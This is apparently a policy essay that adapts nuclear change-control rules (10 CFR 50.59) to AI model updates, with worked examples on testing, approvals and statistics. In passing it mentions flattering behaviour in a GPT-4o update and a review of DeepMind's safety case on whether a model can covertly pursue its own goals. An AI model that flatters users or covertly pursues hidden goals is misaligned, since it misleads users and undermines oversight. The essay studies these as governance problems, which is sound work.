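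OpenAI's internal reviewers can refuse releases as well as sort them. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. A committee of its nonprofit foundation's board can also halt a release. The campaign Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". This is the closest equivalent in AI to the NRC's power to withhold a license amendment, but the committee is part of the organization whose releases it judges.

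### When the old version goes away

A new version also affects people who were satisfied with the old one. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying subscribers within days because many users objected.

Businesses that build on a model lose more than a familiar style when it is replaced. Suppose the pharmacy has pinned its assistant to one version, and the model's developer announces that this version will shut down. The pharmacy's records of how the assistant answered its 500 test questions will not describe the new model. Its fine-tune depends on the old weights, so it has to repeat the training on the new model, where the same data can have quite different effects. Its pharmacists also have to relearn which answers to double-check.

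The successor may be better overall but worse at the pharmacy's task. Claude Opus 4.7 improved on Opus 4.6 in software engineering, vision and following instructions but got worse at finding several facts scattered through a long text, according to All Things How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*. An assistant that reads a whole folder of leaflets before each answer relies on that skill. The developer's triggers would not catch this loss because they are meant to detect a more dangerous model.

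If the pharmacy spent four weeks testing each new version and one came out every six weeks, it would be testing two-thirds of the time. It could test less by skipping versions, but only if the developer kept old ones available long enough. A nuclear plant whose pump supplier closes can buy spares and keep the old pump running for years, but a company that rents a model can't stockpile it, because the model runs on the developer's computers.

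Developers also need to keep their old models for comparison. Anthropic updated its automated audit after launching Opus 4, so when it tested Opus 4.1, it ran the new audit on both models. Without the old model, it could not have told whether a difference in results came from the new model or the new audit. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, which keeps such comparisons possible even after customers lose access.

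Customers who run an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published, can keep it as long as they like, but the developer can't withdraw it if it turns out to be dangerous. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models with hacking skills comparable to Astra's to appear during 2027, according to Help Net Security.

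## A 50.59-style test tried on five AI changes

No published proposal seems to apply the eight criteria of 10 CFR 50.59 to AI models, so the translation below is new and untried in practice. As under the nuclear rule, the company screens a change, evaluates it against written criteria if it might weaken something the safety argument relies on, and needs approval if it meets any criterion. Approval comes from a reviewer outside the company who can refuse, a role that does not yet exist in law for general-purpose models.

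### A safety case that keeps up with the product

AI developers already write documents that might serve as the equivalent of a plant's safety analysis report. A system card describes the tests of one version at its release, and the developer normally writes a new card for the next model instead of updating the old one. Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice must update their model reports, but these cover only large-scale risks, not errors such as wrong medicine doses.

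A safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, is a better reference document. It lists the safeguards the argument relies on, so an engineer can check which of them a change might weaken. But it has to stay current, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) left open when and how developers should update a safety case after release.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "dynamic" safety case, which the developer revises with every update. The safety case's main claim is that the system "remains acceptably safe after update U". The developer supports this claim by showing that it followed a formal change procedure, that tests found no statistically significant decline from the previous version, that safety indicators stayed within preset limits, and that someone approved the revised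 case.

The test for a decline is the weak part. Comparing each version with the previous one lets small declines add up, as the nuclear rule does. A small test also seldom finds a significant decline, so a developer that tests less will pass more easily.

Real safety cases can also be vague about what they cover. Google DeepMind published one arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals of its own. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that six outside reviewers, who spent about four person-months on the case, could not tell whether "the model" meant the language model alone or also the memory, tools and filters around it. The reviewers drew up their own description with eleven components, including prompts, permissions, monitors and the people who can intervene. DeepMind's tests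 covered one of them. DeepMind also extended the case to "immediate successors" within four months but set no measurable limit on how much a successor could differ.

OpenAI has also begun to use safety cases. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in nuclear power. The paper's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the products people use, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out.

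The test therefore depends on a better document than developers are likely to have today. That document would describe the whole system in use, list the harms the developer has analyzed, give a measured failure rate for each safeguard, and name the tests that produced those rates.

### The criteria in AI terms

| Nuclear criterion | AI version: approval needed if the change would | Counterpart |
|---|---|---|
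| Frequency of an accident | make a harm in the safety case more than minimally more frequent, such as wrong doses per million answers | partial: developers measure rates in tests more often than in real use |
| Likelihood of a malfunction | make a safeguard more than minimally more likely to fail, such as a filter for weapons requests | clear |
| Consequences of an accident | make a harm in the safety case more than minimally worse when it happens | none: harm from AI has no common unit |
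| Consequences of a malfunction | make a safeguard's failure more than minimally worse, for example by putting a more capable model behind the same filter | none, for the same reason |
| Accident of a different type | make possible a kind of harm that the safety case doesn't cover | partial: there is no agreed list of harms |
| Malfunction with a different result | let safeguards fail with a result the safety case doesn't cover, such as one fault disabling both the filter and the monitor | partial: few developers have analyzed such failures in full |
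| Fuel-barrier limits | exceed or alter a fixed limit, such as a filter's minimum catch rate or a ban on internet access | clear, where the developer has set limits |
| Methods of analysis | replace or alter a test, a grader or its settings, unless the results are as strict as before | clear |

The two criteria on consequences carry over worst. A plant's owner can compare very different accidents by their radiation dose, but there is no common measure for AI harms as different as a wrong dose of painkiller and a useful answer about a pathogen. A developer could use substitutes, such as the model's score on tests of dangerous abilities, the number of users and the tools the model can reach, and treat a clear rise in any of them as a rise in consequences. Most successor models would then need approval. The reviewers of DeepMind's case point out that developers work to add abilities that undermine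 a claim of inability, whereas plant owners don't try to raise the dose from an accident.

Screening also needs to cover more than edits to the model. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that changes to a system's memory, tool policies and workflows can alter its behavior while the weights stay the same. The screener could ask whether a change might affect anything the model receives, computes or is allowed to do, or anything that checks its answers. A new color for the chat window would pass this screen, but the July 2025 code update to Grok would not have.

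The AI version requires the developer to show that the increase is small. It should not adopt the nuclear industry's practice of resolving doubt in the company's favor during an evaluation.

Caputo's proposal for AI in government decisions instead treats an update as a "material model change" if it significantly affects outcomes, reasoning or particular populations. A move to a new model architecture also counts toward materiality. For example, an agency would set a threshold in advance and check whether an update moves the approval rate for disability benefits by more than that. After a material change, the agency would update its dossier on the system, give notice and explain the expected impact. An update that in effect amends a rule would still need a fresh legal process.

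The reasoning factor covers changes that the eight criteria miss. Suppose a model approves 40% of claims both before and after retraining, but now relies on medical evidence instead of work history. No safeguard has weakened, yet applicants should submit different documents. Caputo suggests comparing the model's internal activations on a fixed set of cases, which only an agency with access to the weights could do. The population factor is easier to adopt. A developer could report failure rates separately for its main groups of users, though it would need more tests for each group.

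### Five changes

New serving software rarely needs approval. Suppose the developer behind the pharmacy's assistant installs a faster version without changing the weights. The developer must still apply the test, because the software changes how the model computes answers. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which scores on reasoning tests shifted with the software configuration and the prompt format. So the developer runs 10,000 saved requests through the old and new software and compares each pair of answers. If the answers differ no more than they do between two runs on the old software, the change screens out.

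The methods criterion matters here too, because the developer's safety tests run on the same software. If the new software alone adds two points to a test score, the next model will seem to have improved by two points more than it has. The developer has to rerun the old model's tests on the new software before using the results as a baseline.

A one-line edit to a system prompt may need a full evaluation. Suppose a pharmacy tells its assistant to keep answers under 60 words. The new line isn't about safety, but the pharmacy's safety case relies on the assistant to warn of the maximum dose whenever somebody asks about a painkiller, and a short answer might leave that out. The pharmacy tests both prompts on 1,500 questions about painkillers. The assistant omits the warning 15 times with the old prompt and 210 times with the new one, far more than the factor of two that the nuclear industry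 allows for a malfunction. The pharmacy could drop the line or apply for approval, but it chooses to redesign the change by adding "except for safety warnings". The count falls to 16, and the edit goes ahead without approval. If the new line had only forbidden the assistant to quote prices, and the same questions had shown no difference, the edit would have needed only screening.

The customer's narrow fine-tune is harder to judge, because even harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals. Nobody can rule out this effect by reading the pharmacy's ten thousand old exchanges with customers, so the finished weights of every fine-tune need an evaluation. The pharmacy can't afford that much testing, but the developer that hosts the fine-tune can. It makes sense to approve a whole class of fine-tunes at once, as with an approved change plan for a medical device. The class might cover customer-service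 data, one fixed training recipe, and a standard set of tests that each fine-tuned model must pass. A fine-tune outside the class, for example to make the assistant recommend treatments, needs its own approval.

A developer needs approval to retrain the model itself and keep the same name. Retraining can change every refusal and every kind of answer at once, and what goes into the training differs each time, so a plan can't specify it in advance.

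OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o was a change of this kind, and requiring approval probably would not have stopped it. OpenAI had no test for flattery, so the safety case might not have listed it as a harm, and an evaluation would have found nothing to count. But the file would have included in-house testers' concerns and a public specification that discouraged flattery. These would at least have given an outside reviewer a reason to ask for a flattery test.

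A successor model always needs approval and a new safety case. A more capable successor can do more damage if a safeguard fails, and it may reach the ability levels at which the developer has promised stronger safeguards. It may also solve the old tests so easily that the developer has to replace them, which is a change of method. Lee and colleagues allow developers to argue that a system is safe because it resembles one already in use, but warn that such analogies weaken as the systems diverge.

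According to *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026), the developer can often reuse task definitions, reference answers, scoring procedures and findings about unchanged parts of the workflow after an update. Claims about what the model produces need new evidence whenever the model changes materially.

The pharmacy has to do its own evaluation when the successor arrives. Badagi and colleagues advise testing the new model with the existing prompts before changing any of them, because a team that changes the model and the prompts at once can't tell which change caused a problem.

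### A year of approvals

The number of approvals such a test would require depends on how often each kind of change occurs. The calendar below and the share of changes that reach each outcome are assumptions about one large developer and its customers.

| Change | Assumed number a year | Screened out | Evaluated, no approval | Approval needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New serving software | 100 | 90 | 10 | 0 |
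| System-prompt edits | 50 | 40 | 8 | 2 |
| Customers' fine-tunes | 200 | 0 | 195 | 5 |
| Retraining under the same name | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Successor models | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 358 | 130 | 213 | 15 |

About one change in 24 needs approval. If each approval took 60 days, two or three changes would be waiting at any time, compared with about 59 if every change needed approval. The class approval for fine-tunes accounts for most of this reduction. Without it, the developer would need 210 approvals a year, and about 35 changes would be waiting at any time.

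The evaluations are the heavier burden. This developer would do 228 a year, mostly because every fine-tune needs one, compared with about five at a nuclear reactor. Most of those evaluations would have to be automated.

The reviewers' workload looks manageable. If each of the eight retrainings and successors took four person-months to review, as DeepMind's case did, the total would be 32 person-months, or less than a year's work for three full-time people. This estimate is probably too low, because the DeepMind review covered one kind of risk and a full safety case covers many.

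The calendar depends most on how often developers release new models. At the six-week pace of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, a developer would release about nine versions a year rather than two. Approvals would rise only from 15 to 22, but a 60-day review would last longer than the gap between versions, so each model would still be under review when its successor was ready. Reviews of successors would have to be cut to about a month, roughly the length of early access that developers now voluntarily give the US government.

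### What it costs to measure a small increase

The nuclear industry treats a 10% rise in the frequency of an accident as minimal. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in 0.10% of a fixed kind of test request, and its developer wants to know whether an update has raised the rate to 0.11%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm (a one-sided 5% significance level) and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real rise (80% power). The number of requests it must send to each version is

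n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the old and new failure rates, and 1.645 and 0.842 are the values from the normal distribution that correspond to 5% and 80%. With rates of 0.0010 and 0.0011, n is about 1.3 million. To detect a doubling to 0.0020, the developer needs about 18,500.

If a person took 30 seconds to grade each answer, 1.3 million answers would take almost 11,000 hours. A program can do the grading, but its mistakes increase the number of requests needed. A grader that wrongly flags one good answer in a thousand would push the measured rates to about 0.20% and 0.21%, and the developer would then need about 2.5 million requests per version. Rarer harms require proportionally more. For a failure that happens once in a million requests, detecting even a doubling takes about 18.5 million requests per version.

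A developer can detect a change with fewer requests if the requests are harder. With attacks that succeed 10% of the time, it needs about 11,600 requests per version to detect a rise to 11%. But it then has to assume that a model which resists these attacks less well will also do worse in ordinary use.

These figures are for a test that looks for a decline, and the developer benefits if it finds none. With only 1,000 requests per version, the test would miss a doubling from 0.10% more than eight times in ten, and the developer could truthfully report no significant decline. A better test would require the developer to show that the rate has not doubled. Lee and colleagues recommend this kind of test, called a non-inferiority test, for comparing an AI system with an accepted alternative, but not for comparing one version with the next. It needs no more requests than the first test. If the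 update has changed nothing, about 12,400 requests per version give the developer an 80% chance of passing.

An 80% chance of passing each test is too low when the safety case lists many harms. If it lists 20 and the tests are independent, a harmless update would pass all of them only about 1% of the time (0.8^20). To give it a 90% chance of passing them all, the developer needs about 35,000 requests for each harm, or 700,000 per version. Assuming each request costs a tenth of a cent, the total is $700, which is little money for a developer but may be more than a customer spends on a fine-tune.

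A factor of two is therefore a workable threshold for a "minimal" increase in harms that occur about once in a thousand test requests. The 10% allowance is impractical for these harms because few developers would run enough tests to tell whether they had exceeded it. For the rarest and worst harms, neither figure can be measured directly, so the decision has to be based on tests of the model's abilities and its safeguards.

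### Harms that nobody has listed

The criterion on new types of accident works only if there is a list of the types already considered. Lee and colleagues consider it infeasible to list all of an AI's hazards in advance, because developers discover many abilities and risks only by testing the finished model. Existing lists are short. Google DeepMind's framework covers misuse, AI research and misalignment, and the reviewers of its safety case note that it leaves out plain mistakes and combinations of the three. Almost any harm counts as new when the list is short, and almost none does when the list is vague.

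Nuclear regulators also started with an incomplete list and added to it as plants had accidents, and there are more and more AI incidents to learn from. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, its attorney general alleged 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Badagi and colleagues want every incident turned into a test case, with an explanation of why the existing tests missed it. If a regulator kept one shared list, a developer could not write its own list to suit itself.

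A growing list protects against repeats of a harm but not its first occurrence, so the developer also needs to limit how many people an unexpected harm can reach. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that predict their physical surroundings, recommends running an update in "shadow" mode, where its answers have no effect, or giving it a small share of the work before it gets full authority. It also warns that successful adaptation is not evidence that the system is still safe after the update. A trial with 1% of users would not have stopped the flattery in GPT-4o, because users liked it, but it would probably have exposed the July version of Grok within hours.

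### Developers as their own judges

The developer would screen its own changes, run its own tests and decide whether it needs approval, as Edison did at San Onofre. It would also have more to gain than Edison did from deciding that it doesn't, because it can lose customers to a competitor during a delay of a few weeks.

AI companies have begun to let outside assessors work on site. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November 2026, names four organizations that will examine its models and safeguards this way: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the task, they can see unreleased versions, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the staff who built them. Apollo will have six people there for four months, and METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

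thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had pledged in September. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. These limits matter less for change control than the subject of the assessments, which is how the models behave in training and internal use, not whether the company sorts its updates correctly.

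An audit of screened-out changes would test the sorting directly. In the assumed calendar, the developer screens out 130 changes a year. If 13 of those decisions were wrong, an auditor who rechecked 20 at random would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one mistake. If three were wrong, the chance would fall to about 40%, so the auditor should also pick some changes deliberately, starting with any that preceded a jump in complaints.

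The audit needs a record of the changes the developer screened out, which the nuclear rule does not require. The change log in Caputo's dossier would be suitable. It covers retraining, fine-tuning, new data sources and changes to the processing before and after the model, with the reason for each. The nuclear rule's 24-month reports would come much too late for a model that may no longer be in use by then. The rule does require a report every six months for a new plant with a combined licence, from the application until the NRC makes its final findings before operation.

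Auditors should also check that the developer did not use the same scores to choose a version and to judge it, since the best of several candidates may have scored highest by luck. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* calls for evaluating the chosen successor separately.

### Small steps away from the approved version

Permitted increases compound under the nuclear rule, and they would compound faster in a product that changes every week. Measuring every update against a fixed baseline prevents this. Suppose a reviewer approved the model with a failure rate of 0.10% and a limit of 0.20%, and four updates then bring the measured rate to 0.12%, 0.15%, 0.19% and 0.22%. None comes close to doubling the previous rate, so all four would pass under a literal translation of 50.59. The fourth exceeds the fixed limit and needs approval, although its rate is only 16% higher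 than the third's.

A fixed baseline can also allow a large decline between versions. If the developer improves the rate to 0.05% and a later update raises it to 0.19%, the update is within the limit even though the rate has nearly quadrupled. The developer should therefore compare each version with both the approved one and the previous one, as the FDA advises for medical devices, and apply for approval if the rate has more than doubled against either. It also has to keep the approved version usable so that it can run new tests on that version and the updated one.

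The baseline goes out of date as people find new attacks and new uses. A full review at fixed intervals would let the reviewer reset it, add harms to the list and replace tests that have become too easy. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) recommends reassessing a system at regular intervals as well as after major changes and when someone identifies an unexpected risk. Promises to test continually are a poor substitute for fixed intervals. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 0% for the frequency of its evaluations because it had promised them on an "ongoing basis" without giving specifics. The paper calls for an interval based on both elapsed time and growth in effective compute.

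A yearly review would fit the assumed calendar, with an earlier review if effective compute quadruples first. A successor model would usually trigger a review within the year, so the fixed date would matter most for old models that stay in use.

### Fixes that cannot wait

An urgent safety fix should not wait 60 days for approval, but hurried changes cause accidents too. Reviewers of DeepMind's safety case cite two cases in which a single change did enormous damage under ordinary oversight. In July 2024 a faulty configuration update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed erroneous code that sent more than four million orders into the stock market within 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million.

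Returning to an approved version should need no new approval unless the system around the model has changed. For example, if the developer has since connected the model to customers' bank accounts, the earlier approval did not cover the old version with that access.

The developer could release a fix that only tightens a safeguard at once and evaluate it afterwards, say within a week. But tightening can also do harm. A filter that blocks more questions about overdoses may turn away a parent whose child has swallowed tablets. So before everyone gets the fix, the developer should release it to a small share of users for an hour or two and replay a standard set of harmless requests. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) suggests a similar split for autonomous systems, in which lightweight checks rerun automatically and people review the most important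 claims.

Developers would be tempted to label ordinary updates as fixes. It would help to define a fix narrowly, as a change to one safeguard and nothing else, and to penalize developers who miss the deadline for evaluating it. Holding a developer's other releases until the evaluation is finished would be a better penalty than withdrawing the fix, which would bring the danger back.
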